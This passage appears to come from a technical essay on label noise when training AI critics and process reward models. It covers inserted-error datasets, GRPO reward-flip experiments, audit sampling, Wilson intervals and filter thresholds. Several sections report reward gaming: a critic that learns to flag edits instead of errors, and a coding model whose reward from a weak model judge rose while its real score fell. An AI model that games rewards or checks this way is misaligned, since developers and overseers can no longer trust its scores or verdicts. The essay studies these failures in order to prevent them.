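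A critic can tolerate more random noise in labels that name a location than in correct-or-incorrect verdicts, because the false labels are spread over many locations. Suppose each solution has eight steps and 60% of the labels name the wrong step. If those labels are spread evenly over the other seven steps, each of the seven gets about 9% of the labels and the true step gets 40%, so the critic matches the labels most often by naming the true step. If the false labels all name the step after the true one, that step gets 60%, and the critic learns to point one step late.

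### A 5% error rate that reverses the lesson

The formula assumes that false labels are unrelated to anything the critic can see in the work. Inserted errors easily violate this, because every failed insertion is still an edit, and edits can leave traces such as an unusually phrased condition.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples. Half are unedited correct work. The other half are edited and labelled "flawed", but 10% of the edits introduce no error. The table compares a truthful critic with one that flags whatever looks edited.

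| Examples | Label | Truthful critic scores | Critic that flags edits scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 genuine inserted errors | Flawed | 450 | 450 |
| 50 harmless edits | Flawed | 0 | 50 |
| 500 untouched correct works | Correct | 500 | 500 |
| Total | | 950 (95%) | 1,000 (100%) |

The condition that a + b is below 1 has to hold separately for every kind of work the critic can tell apart. Overall, 5% of the labels are false, and the formula with a and b both at 5% would predict a gap of 0.9 in favour of the truth. But the rate of false labels is 0 for the genuine errors and the untouched work, and 100% for the harmless edits. For those edits, a and b are both 1 and the expected reward is 1 − r, so the critic is rewarded exactly when its verdict is wrong.

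A critic that flags edits rather than errors would be useless on real work, where nobody has inserted anything. It might approve a serious bug because the code reads naturally, or object to correct code because the phrasing is odd.

Even if every edit had been a genuine error, both critics would score 100%, so the reward would not favour the truthful one. The 50 false labels give the shortcut critic the higher score. Adding changes confirmed to have no effect, labelled as correct, would help the truthful critic, because each one adds a point to its score and nothing to the other's. In this dataset, the truthful critic would score higher once there were more than 50 of these examples.

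The same calculation applies to any feature that correlates with false labels. If most failed insertions change a boundary comparison, a critic can learn to object to boundary comparisons. If most come from one project or one inserting model, it can learn to recognise that project's or model's style. Either can happen even when the overall rate of false labels is low.

### Flawed solutions labelled correct

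The most direct evidence comes from experiments on process reward models, which are critics that score each step of a solution. One group planted false labels at known rates, though none of the groups inserted errors into correct work. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train such a model from only one label per whole solution.

The model reads a solution and estimates, after each step, the probability that an error has occurred by that point. The method combines these estimates into a weighted average for the whole solution, in which an estimate p has a weight proportional to e^(p/α). When the setting α is small, the highest estimate dominates. With α = 0.2, estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 combine to 0.87, whereas their plain average is 0.4. Training moves the weighted average towards the solution's label, so the model has to learn which step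 is wrong without step-level labels.

Suppose the solution with those estimates does go wrong at its third step but is falsely labelled "correct". Training then lowers the combined figure, and because the third step carries about 95% of the weight, nearly all of the change falls on the one estimate that was right.

In the noise experiment, Jia and colleagues started with 30,000 solutions, half containing an error, whose steps people had checked. They replaced between 5% and 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones but kept the label "correct". They trained a model based on Qwen3 4B on each version and tested it on *ProcessBench*. A model gets credit for a flawed solution only if it identifies the earliest wrong step, and for a correct solution only if it reports no error. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracies on flawed and correct solutions, so it is low if either is low.

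| Correct solutions replaced | False labels as a share of all labels | F1, grade-school problems | F1, Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | Average F1, all four problem sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 78.08 | 52.76 | 64.31 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 72.77 | 52.76 | 62.43 |
| 10% | 5% | 76.42 | 50.33 | 62.42 |
| 15% | 7.5% | 74.61 | 52.02 | 62.81 |
| 20% | 10% | 73.81 | 52.35 | 61.95 |

The highest rate of false labels lowered performance by 2.4 points, and the lowest rate lowered it by almost as much. The scores don't fall steadily as the rate rises, and the grade-school score varies by several points, so much of the variation between noise rates is probably chance. For comparison, leaving out one detail of how the method computes its updates lowered performance by 1.85 points with no false labels. Jia and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to this kind of noise, which seems fair for the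 range they tested.

Their 20% is a share of the correct half, so at most a tenth of all the labels were false. Those labels marked flawed replacements as correct, which is the opposite of labelling a harmless edit as an error. The same mistake occurs when a base has an undetected error, or when a genuine bug passes weak tests and is put among the correct examples. The flawed replacements came from the same kind of source as the other solutions, so they probably shared no visible feature that a critic could use as a shortcut.

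There is less evidence on the effect of labelling correct work as flawed. The verifier that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained on Lean labels did well even though some of the proofs labelled flawed may have been correct, but nobody trained another copy on the same proofs with those labels corrected.

### Labels made by sampling continuations

Many process reward models learn from step labels that contain far more mistakes. To label a step, a developer gives a model the solution up to that step and has it finish the problem several times. Under the most common rule, the step counts as correct if at least one attempt reaches the known answer. This method needs no human annotators, but its results depend on how well the model can finish the problem.

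If a step is wrong but the model repairs it in a quarter of its attempts, the chance that at least one of eight attempts reaches the right answer is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%, so the step will usually be labelled correct. If a step is right but the problem is so hard that only one attempt in ten succeeds, all eight attempts fail 43% of the time, and the step is labelled wrong. Both kinds of mislabelling are systematic, since the first depends on how easily the model can repair the error and the second on how hard the problem is.

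Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, compared such labels with the human annotations in *ProcessBench*. They also measured how often the labelling model solved each problem from scratch, which they call its self-confidence. Labels that put the first error too early came mostly from problems the model rarely solved. When the model usually solved the problem, its labels were more reliable, but the errors it marked were often placed a little too late, which teaches a critic to point at a later step.

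They use the same measure to reduce the noise. They label steps only in problems that the model solves often enough, and accept correct solutions to those problems without sampling. Near the supposed first error, where the labels are least certain, they replace the yes-or-no label with the success rate from that step divided by the success rate on the whole problem, capped at 1. If three of eight attempts from a step succeed and the model solves the whole problem 75% of the time, the step gets a label of 0.375 / 0.75, or 0.5. Without the division, every step of a hard problem would look doubtful when the model is weak.

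A model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained on 197,000 of these examples reached an average F1 of 59.1 on *ProcessBench*. The same base model scored 19.9 before training, 28.9 when trained on an older collection of uncorrected sampled labels, and 56.5 when trained on human labels. Ding and colleagues quote the gain from 19.9 to 59.1, but that includes everything the model learned from the data, not just the benefit of cleaner labels. They also report that a model trained without their remedies quickly overfitted to the noise.

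The average hides a difference that matters to anyone using the critic. These are the two accuracies used to calculate the F1 scores on OlympiadBench, one of the harder sets.

| Training labels | Finds the first error in flawed solutions | Approves correct solutions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled, uncorrected (older collection) | 7.4% | 93.8% | 13.7 |
| Sampled, with Ding and colleagues' remedies | 44.2% | 47.8% | 45.9 |
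| Human | 35.7% | 87.3% | 50.7 |

The critic trained on uncorrected labels approved almost everything. This could be because its labels often marked wrong steps as correct, although the data also differed in other ways. The remedies made the critic much better at finding errors, but it then objected to more than half of the correct solutions, compared with about one in eight for the critic trained on human labels.

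In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared labels from sampled attempts with human labels on a sample of steps. The two agreed only 61% to 67% of the time, depending on the model that made the attempts, so a third or more of the labels from sampled attempts were false.

They removed some of the false labels by having another model read each successful attempt and check whether it succeeded by explicitly correcting the step in question. If so, they no longer counted the attempt as evidence that the step was correct. Agreement with the human labels rose to between 67% and 71%.

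They then trained the critic in rounds. After each round, the critic scored every step in the training data, and its score replaced any label that differed from it by more than a threshold. The threshold fell from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1. For example, a step labelled 1 that the critic scored 0.4 would be labelled 0.4 for the next round.

Average F1 on *ProcessBench* rose from 30.4 with the raw labels to 44.3 after the correction check and 57.4 after the retraining. One example problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The critic trained on raw labels gave the incorrect step 88.9 out of 100, while the critics from the two later stages gave it 42.6 and 35.8.

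With the correction check, label agreement for the model that made the training labels rose only from 66.5% to 69.3%, but the critic's score rose by almost 14 points. One likely reason is that the check removed a single kind of false label, which had consistently trained the critic to excuse errors that were later corrected. If so, removing a few systematic mistakes can help the critic more than removing a larger number at random.

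Retraining on the critic's own scores is risky for inserted errors because the critic may have learned the pattern in the false labels. Xie and colleagues justify this retraining by arguing that, after the check, a strong disagreement between critic and label more often means that the label is wrong, but that doesn't hold once the critic has learned such a pattern. A critic that flags whatever looks edited would agree with every false label in the 1,000-example dataset, so retraining would correct none of them. It would also flag any confirmed harmless edits among the correct examples, and the procedure would replace their true labels with the critic's mistaken scores.

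### Noisy rewards for models that write code

In the most systematic test of random reward noise, Plesner and colleagues trained models to write Python, not to critique it. The models, mainly Qwen3 8B, trained on 374 problems from MBPP. Each problem has three tests, and a program's reward was the share it passed. During training, the researchers flipped test results with a set probability p. They then measured the trained models on 90 other problems, using the unaltered test results.

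They trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts each problem several times, here 16. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely.

In the main experiment, each flip reversed every result for all 16 attempts. This replaces each reward r with 1 − r, which changes the sign of the normalised rewards. Flips happen with probability p, so on average the normalised rewards are 1 − 2p times their correct values, as in the formula for verdicts. The scores below are averages of two evaluations late in training, over three to six runs for each noise rate.

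| Chance of a flip | Signal left (1 − 2p) | Score late in training | Difference from clean training, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 | |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.882 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |

Plesner and colleagues found an average loss of under 1 point at every mislabelling rate they tested up to 20%, about 2 points at 30%, and much more at 40%. At 50% the score fell to 0.355 and varied greatly between runs. The intervals are wide, and at 20% the data are compatible with a loss of almost 3 points. Plesner and colleagues state that their results do not establish a general tolerance threshold. The intervals also cover only the variation between training runs, not how the results would change with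 other test problems.

Noise did less harm when it flipped whole groups than when it flipped single attempts or test results. At a noise rate of 10%, the final score was 0.883 with whole-group flips, compared with 0.884 for clean training. It was 0.863 when each attempt could flip independently, and 0.852 when each test result could. Whole-group flips also did the least harm in a second model, GLM4 9B, but most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

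The average reward is the same under all these patterns, but the results can still differ. Suppose all 16 attempts pass every test. Their rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from the group. If a flip hits the whole group, all the rewards become 0 and the model still learns nothing. If a flip hits one attempt, its reward becomes 0 while the other 15 stay at 1. After normalising, that attempt scores −3.75 and the others score +0.25, which pushes the model strongly away from a correct program.

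A false label on a stored example resembles the milder pattern, because every attempt at the example is judged by the same wrong standard. But a false label stays the same throughout training, whereas Plesner and colleagues redrew the noise each time a problem came up. Their settings imply that the model trained on each problem about 33 times. At a 20% noise rate, the rewards for a problem would be reversed about seven of those times and correct the other 26 or so. If the flips had been fixed, about 75 of the 374 problems would have had reversed rewards every time. The model might still have learned enough from the other 299, but the experiment can't show whether it would.

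The noise also did not affect the penalty of 0.25 that the model received for every answer without a properly marked block of code. Early in training the model often ran out of space before finishing, so part of its improvement may come from learning to complete its answers. A critic learning to tell real errors from harmless edits would not have this extra signal.

Plesner and colleagues also tested whether wrongly granting rewards does more harm than wrongly withholding them, which would help a developer set a filter. They trained with 25 combinations of the two error rates, but the experiment leaves the question open because their method of adding noise made the two kinds of mistake almost interchangeable. Whenever only one kind occurred in a group of ordinary answers, all the rewards in that group became equal and the model learned nothing from it.

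One experiment made the errors more like a real checker's by replacing the tests with a model that read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score during training was 0.871, compared with 0.900 with the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.704, and it fell to 0.652 by the end of training even as the judge's rewards rose. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong results.

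The 0.704 is lower than the 0.817 from randomly flipping whole groups at a rate of 40%. A plausible explanation is that a judge tends to make the same mistake on the same kind of program, and a model in training can learn to produce more programs of that kind. This is unproven, because there was only one run with each judge and the judges differed in more than their error rates. A critic could learn to flag edits in the same way.

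### Studies that reach different conclusions

Plesner and colleagues cite several studies of noisy rewards that seem to disagree. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analysed the mathematics of noise in GRPO and tested it on a 3-billion-parameter model that wrote code. It predicts that noise mainly slows learning as long as the rewards remain informative, which fits the shrinking gap in the formula. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen models could improve at mathematics even with incorrect rewards. *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) responded to that study, arguing that noise does hurt performance.

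These conclusions conflict less than the titles suggest, because the studies used different tasks, models and kinds of noise. If a model improves even when its rewards are wrong, the training is probably bringing out an ability it already had, so its tolerance for noise is weak evidence of how a model learns something new. Deciding whether a subtle edit breaks a program may well be a new skill for a small critic, so a developer should be cautious about applying a 20% tolerance for code-writing models to a critic's labels.

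*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) covers mathematics, with unequal rates for the two kinds of mistake and with model judges. Plesner and colleagues note that its results cannot be compared directly with theirs because the evaluations differ.

### Correcting for a known error rate

A developer who knows a and b can undo the shrinkage on average by replacing the critic's reward R with (R − a) / (1 − a − b). When a and b are both 10%, a reward of 1 becomes 1.125 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.125. A right verdict then receives 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 on average, and a wrong one receives 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0, as they would with perfect labels.

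The correction stretches the noise along with the signal, so it doesn't reduce the number of examples the critic needs. With GRPO it can have no effect at all, because if a and b are the same for every attempt in a group, subtracting the group's average and dividing by its spread cancels both the shift and the stretch. In *Noise-Corrected GRPO*, Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025) instead derive a correction for the gradient, which determines how each update changes the model. Plesner and colleagues trained without any correction, so their results don't show when one would help.

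Corrections of this kind require an estimate of the noise rate and assume that the noise is random. If a developer measured 5% false labels in the 1,000-example dataset and corrected every reward accordingly, the critic that flags edits would still score higher than the truthful one. The correction treats all the examples alike, but the noise rate is 0 for 950 of them and 100% for the other 50.

The remedies of Ding and colleagues and of Xie and colleagues are less limited in this way because they adjust each label using information about how it arose. Ding and colleagues use the labelling model's success on the particular problem, and Xie and colleagues use the text of each attempt. For inserted errors, this information might be the type of edit, whether a test confirmed it, and which model made it. A developer could then give less weight to unconfirmed edits of a type that often does nothing,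 instead of applying one rate to the whole dataset.

### Learning by imitation

All the results for code writers come from reinforcement learning, but developers also fine-tune critics to imitate written critiques, and the two methods respond differently to the same false labels. Reinforcement learning pushes a critic towards whichever verdict gets more reward on average. If 9% of the labels on some kind of correct work are false and the critic can't tell which, calling the work correct still gets far more reward, and with enough training the critic will nearly always call it correct.

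A model trained to imitate reproduces the proportions in its data. In the 1,000-example dataset, 550 works are correct, but 50 of those are labelled "flawed". A critic that imitated the labels perfectly but couldn't recognise the harmless edits would object to about 9% of correct work if the developer sampled its answers at random. Asking for its single most likely verdict would remove most of these objections. That method is harder to apply to a full written critique, because once the model has begun a sentence about a supposed bug, the most likely continuation describes one.

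False critiques can also teach a general habit even if their details contradict each other. If a thousand critiques each invent a different fault in correct code, no one fault appears often enough for the model to learn it, but every critique trains the model to object to working code.

The evidence for critic training is weaker because the studies that measured noise rates did not fine-tune models on written critiques. The closest comparison is in *CECOR*, where filtering the training examples helped models that correct false claims. *CECOR* doesn't report what share of the unfiltered labels were false, so its result supports filtering but doesn't show how much noise would have been acceptable.

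## Auditing a finished dataset and setting the strictness of the filters

Plesner and colleagues flipped some rewards on purpose, so they knew how many were wrong. A developer with a finished dataset needs people to read a sample to estimate the share of false labels and find out which kinds of example have them. Reading the sample also helps show whether the filters are too loose or too strict.

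### Drawing and reading the sample

An audit takes six steps.

1. Divide the dataset by source (the model or rule that made the change, and where the base came from) and by type of error, and draw examples at random from each group.
2. Mix in some correct work, so that readers can't assume every example has an error.
3. Give each example to two people, who see the task and the work but not the label. They write down whether the work is wrong, where and why.
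4. Show them the label, the base and any witness, and ask whether each part of the label is true.
5. Have a third person settle the cases where the two still disagree.
6. Report the share of false labels, with an interval, for each group and for the whole dataset.

Step 3 hides the label because readers who know where the bug is meant to be tend to look there and agree. Step 4 is necessary because people overlook subtle bugs. If both readers miss the dropped endpoint in the counting function, the label is still true, and seeing the failing list 3, 5, 8 should convince them. Their notes from step 3 can also reveal errors that the label leaves out.

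Annotators need written rules, and the first version is rarely good enough. For *Defects4C* (2025), a collection of real C and C++ bugs, two experienced annotators labelled half of the candidates and reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.48. They refined the categories and criteria, and kappa rose to 0.70 on the other half, then to 0.88 in a third round after more discussion. Part of the last gain may come from the two annotators getting used to each other's judgments, so new annotators would test the rules better.

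In *VICBench* (2026), a person and an AI agent each looked for the change that had introduced a security flaw into a project, and they agreed in 71 of 100 cases. A second person decided the 29 cases they disagreed on after reading the first person's notes and the agent's reasoning. This saves time, but a persuasive wrong argument could sway the second person. A senior security engineer then checked 11 random cases from the final 100 and confirmed them all, but finding no errors in 11 cases is compatible with an error rate as high as 26%.

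A program that inserts an error also records a label for it. *Aegis* (2025), which covers errors injected into the work of several cooperating AI agents, treats the program as a fourth annotator alongside three human experts. It first measures how well the experts agree with one another, then how well the program's labels agree with each expert's. If the two figures are close, the audit gives no reason to trust the program's labels less than a person's.

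Reviewers will be unsure about some examples, so it is best to report the error rate both with those examples counted as correct and with them counted as wrong. An expert who reviewed 400 product labels for *SynthAVE* agreed with 382, rejected 12 and could not decide on 6. The error rate is 3.0% if the undecided labels count as correct and 4.5% if they count as wrong.

### Twelve false labels in 200

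Suppose the readers find 12 false labels in a simple random sample of 200. The best estimate of the rate is 6%, but another sample would probably give a different count. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates. For an observed rate p in a sample of n, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.06 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%.

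The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 2.7% to 9.3% here, but it fails when false labels are rare. If the readers find none in 200, it gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 1.9%.

Small samples give imprecise estimates of the error rate. In *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a researcher rechecked 48 human annotations without seeing the originals and found one mistake, a rate of 2.1% with a confidence interval from 0.4% to 10.9%. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many examples. If an audit found 48 false labels in 800 examples, the estimated rate would be 6%, with an interval from 4.6% to 7.9%.

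The same count of 12 in 200 means something different if the developer drew equal numbers from groups of unequal size.

| Source of the change | Examples in the dataset | Examples read | False labels found | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 8,000 | 100 | 2 | 2% (0.6% to 7.0%) |
| A model | 2,000 | 100 | 10 | 10% (5.5% to 17.4%) |

Weighting each rate by the size of its group gives 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%, or 3.6% for the whole dataset. The group rates are more useful than this total, since false labels do the most harm when they are concentrated in one recognisable kind of work.

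Examples from the same base are not independent. If ten altered copies share a base with an unlisted error, a sample containing several of them counts one mistake repeatedly. The developer can draw only one example per base or calculate the interval by resampling whole bases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the second method on 82 scientific papers, each of which supplied many pairs of reviewers' comments. The researchers draw 82 papers at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the rate. They do this 10,000 times and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

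An audit can also look for the cause of each false label. In *X-Coder* (2026), people read 150 synthetic programming tasks and judged 12.7% of the reference solutions and 12.7% of the test labels wrong. Of the wrong labels, 94% came from tasks that specified only a function's header, with no input and output format, which produced tests with empty expected outputs. The researchers added a simple rule to detect this fault. A developer who does the same needs a fresh sample to measure the new error rate, because the rule was designed around mistakes in the first sample.

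An audit can also show that a critic's apparent weakness comes from faulty labels. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tests models as reviewers of chip-design code, and most models missed 30% to 50% of the bugs in one group. The researchers then audited the simulations that had supplied the labels and traced the high miss rate to faulty checks.

### Correcting a rate measured by a model

A model judge can read the whole dataset, but it misses some false labels and flags some true ones. Its sensitivity is the share of false labels that it flags, and its specificity is the share of true labels that it passes. If both are known, the Rogan–Gladen formula, which dates from 1978, recovers the true rate:

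true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% flags 9% of 10,000 labels as wrong. The true rate of wrong labels is then (0.09 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or about 5.3%. More than half of the judge's 900 flags are false alarms, because it flags about 470 correct labels and only about 430 wrong ones.

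People have to estimate the sensitivity and specificity by labelling a calibration set, and small errors in those estimates can change the corrected rate considerably. In this example, the corrected rate would be 2.7% if the specificity were 93% and 7.8% if it were 97%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If the estimates came from 100 true and 100 false labels, the corrected rate of 5.3% would have a margin of about 5.5 percentage points either way.

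Reading 200 random examples by hand would give a margin of about 3 points, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts don't improve the estimate here. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot, followed by more human labels for whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. In this example, using 180 true labels and 20 false ones would reduce the margin to about 4.3 points, which is still worse than reading by hand. When false labels are rare, a judge improves the estimate only if its false alarms are even rarer. A judge that wrongly flagged only 1% of true labels would give a margin of about 2.5 points with the original 100 true and 100 false labels.

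The correction also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on every kind of example. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this by having models grade other models' answers. He scored each judge by its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 when grading answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.18 when grading answers from Gemma 3. In his simulations, sharing one calibration between two models could make the comparison between them worse than using the judge's uncorrected verdicts. A developer should therefore calibrate the judge separately for each source of inserted errors.

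No correction helps if the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor transaction agents, describes such a case and concludes that a reported rate of 0% can't put a limit on the true rate without independent human data. A judge that can't detect one kind of false label would report 0% even if the dataset were full of such labels.

### Reading what the filters discarded

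An audit of the kept examples can't show how many genuine errors the filters threw away. For that, people have to read a sample of the discarded ones.

Two projects that generate training images have checked both the images their filters kept and those they rejected. In *VisionFoundry* (2026), people examined 140 candidates and found that 1 of the 100 the filter had kept was wrong and 10 of the 40 it had rejected were right. In *Gen-n-Val* (2025), 17 of 300 accepted images were faulty (5.7%), and 96 of 300 rejected images were usable (32.0%). The researchers kept the filter strict because they consider accepting a faulty image more harmful to training data than rejecting a usable one. That is a reasonable choice when candidates are easy to generate and the rejected ones resemble the accepted ones.

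But the discarded examples may differ from the kept ones. Suppose a model inserts 1,000 swapped operators and 1,000 boundary errors, all genuine, and the tests catch 90% of the first kind and 40% of the second. The finished dataset has 900 swapped operators and 400 boundary errors, so boundary errors have fallen from 50% to 31% of the total. Every label is correct, so an audit of the kept examples would find nothing wrong.

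*Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026) describes the same problem in photographs of people. Keeping only photographs with a reliable estimate of the body's pose can remove examples useful for training a model to detect people. The paper recommends sampling both the accepted and the rejected photographs, and reporting what share of each important group the filter keeps. For inserted errors, the groups would be the types of error and their sources.

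### Why a high pass rate can mislead

Filters favour errors that are easy to confirm, which may not be the most useful for training. The best evidence comes from software-repair agents. Yang and colleagues kept a *SWE-smith* bug only if it broke a test, and they compared how well bugs made by different methods trained a repair agent. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet try to repair 1,000 bugs made by each method, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 507 successful repairs per method and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

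| How the bug was made | Candidates that broke a test | Successful repairs from 1,000 bugs | Real issues resolved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model edits a function to insert a bug | 56.0% | 802 | 5.7% |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 507 | 8.8% |
| Rules edit the code | 40.2% | 745 | 8.6% |
| A model undoes a past change | 33.8% | 557 | 9.2% |

The bugs that a model inserted on request passed the filter most often but trained the agent worst, so pass rate would have been a poor basis for choosing a method. These bugs were also the easiest to repair, which may be part of the reason. Each score has a margin of 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the differences among the other three methods mean little. The results also come from one small model and a few hundred repairs per method.

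In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared intended and unintended bugs more directly. They asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 either to insert a bug into a project or to add a feature to it, and kept the result if it broke an existing test. The bugs accidentally introduced while adding features changed 4.2 files on average, against 1.3 for the intended bugs. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 41.4% of the accidental bugs and 54.6% of the intended ones. Most of the intended bugs involved shared or stale data, a kind of bug the instructions had suggested.

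Sonwane and colleagues first trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 5,600 successful repairs from existing collections, and it resolved 49.87% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Another 1,200 repairs of unintended bugs raised this to 51.93%, while the same number of repairs of intended bugs left it at 49.87%. Extra repairs from the two existing collections raised it to between 50.5% and 50.8%. They conclude that unintended bugs are more efficient training data. The gain of about two points is roughly ten issues, averaged over three runs. When they trained a 14-billion-parameter model the same way, its score fell from 41.13% to 40.40%, though reinforcement learning on the unintended bugs raised it to 42.20%.

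Rewarding a model for breaking tests can make the problem worse over time. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to insert bugs into short Python programs and to repair them. The model earned a reward for inserting a bug if the bug broke a test and some, but not all, of four repair attempts succeeded. The bugs became harder during training, but the tests could not measure whether they resembled real mistakes. The model's ability to repair realistic bugs improved at first and then declined, especially for bugs made by people.

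Choi and colleagues then collected 900 reference bugs from people and from models that had failed to solve a task. They added a reward for inserting similar bugs and mixed some of the reference bugs into the repair training.

| Training | Average share of bugs repaired |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8% |
| Self-play rewarded by tests alone | 29.1% |
| With reference bugs in the repair training | 29.5% |
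| With the similarity reward | 30.9% |
| With both | 36.1% |

As few as 50 reference bugs helped. Using only human-written bugs as references gave the best results on that kind of bug but a lower average across all four kinds. A developer who adjusts an error-inserting model to produce more confirmed errors could use a similar set of natural mistakes to check that the inserted ones still look real.

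A bug can also be real and realistic but too hard to learn from. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 63 bugs that had passed their checks, each with four repair attempts by the model in training. All four attempts failed on 47 bugs and all four succeeded on 3. GRPO gets no training signal when every attempt earns the same reward, so it could not learn from these 50 valid bugs (79.4%). A stronger model repaired 17 of the 47 at least once, and its repairs could serve as examples to imitate.

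All four studies concern agents that know there is a bug and have to repair it. A critic has to decide whether there is one, so the same bugs may rank differently as training data for a critic. *RTLReviewBench* comes closer because its models act as reviewers. On 42 chip designs, twelve models together missed 28 of 504 bugs that came from models' own faulty code, but only 9 of 504 inserted by changing a single operator or comparison. They rejected correct designs about equally often in both conditions (22% and 21%). The researchers suggest that a swapped operator stands out more than a bug in code that a model wrote to look right. The inserted bugs were easier to find, but nobody trained a critic on either kind.

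### Genuine errors that taught little

Perfect labels don't guarantee that a model learns to recognise natural mistakes. Wu, Kapur and colleagues tested this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), using four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. They used three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. A program solved the problems step by step, so the correct version of every step was known and every inserted error was certain to be genuine.

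In a fifth of the training solutions, between one and four steps were replaced with false ones. Each false step was followed by a sentence admitting the mistake, then the correct step. The models learned to produce the admission and the correction, but not the false step. A second copy of each model was trained only on correct solutions.

Multiplication accuracy rose by less than 5 points at best. On Sudoku, accuracy rose by about 10 points for the Qwen and Llama models and not at all for Gemma. To see why, the researchers stopped solutions right after their first error and asked the models to continue. Some errors were inserted, and the others came from the copies trained on correct solutions.

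| Model and task | Recognised inserted errors | Recognised natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the best case, Qwen corrected 99% of the inserted multiplication errors but only 40% of the natural ones. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the original mistake a quarter of the time.

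The inserted errors were not obviously unrealistic. For multiplication, the researchers took 100 natural errors from each model and drew 10,000 inserted errors for the same step. The exact natural error appeared among them at least 95% of the time for every model. The researchers' explanation is that models make natural errors in particular contexts, and training on inserted errors did not teach them to recognise errors there. A model can easily learn to notice a wrong digit at a random place, but it still misses one that it had rated most likely itself.

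The experiment is only partly comparable with critic training. The models were tiny and had to notice their own mistakes while solving a problem, whereas a critic reads finished work, often by another model. They also learned only by imitation, without reinforcement learning. Still, the result gives a developer good reason to test a critic on natural errors before tightening the check on inserted ones. If the critic catches most inserted errors but few natural ones, cleaner labels are unlikely to help much.

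### Choosing what to do with each example

A filter should be stricter when false labels do more harm. Suppose one false label does as much harm as k genuine examples do good, and an example has a probability g of being genuine. Keeping the example helps on average if g is greater than k × (1 − g), which means g is above k / (k + 1). This threshold is 80% when k = 4 and 95% when k = 19.

k is high when the dataset is small, when the false labels fall on one recognisable kind of work, or when the examples are for testing critics. It is lower when the false labels are scattered and genuine examples are plentiful. Developers will rarely know k exactly, but even a rough guess is enough to choose which examples people should read. Measured in genuine examples, a correct human verdict is worth the smaller of g and k × (1 − g). With k = 4, that is 0.8 for an example with g = 80%, but only 0.2 for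 one with g = 95%, so people should start with the examples near the threshold.

When an error is real but its description is wrong, relabelling the example is often better than discarding it. Wang and colleagues had a second model classify their altered translations again, so they could keep an example even if the first model had given it the wrong category.

| Evidence about the example | If a false label does little harm | If a false label does a lot of harm |
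|---|---|---|
| A witness that the task allows exposes the error, and undoing the change removes it | Keep | Keep, and have people read a sample for wrong descriptions and unlisted errors |
| A witness exposes an error, but the location or description doesn't fit | Relabel | Send to a person to confirm the new label |
| The versions are identical apart from comments, or a proof shows that they behave the same | Relabel as correct | Relabel as correct once there is strong evidence that the base is correct |
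| Tests and searches find no difference, and there is no proof | Discard | Send to a person if the type of error is rare, otherwise discard |
| A model judge accepts the error and cites evidence that a program can find in the material | Keep, and record that only a judge confirmed it | Send to a person |
| Judges or readers disagree | Discard | Send to a person |
| The base already has an error | Relabel to include it | Repair the base and insert the errors again |
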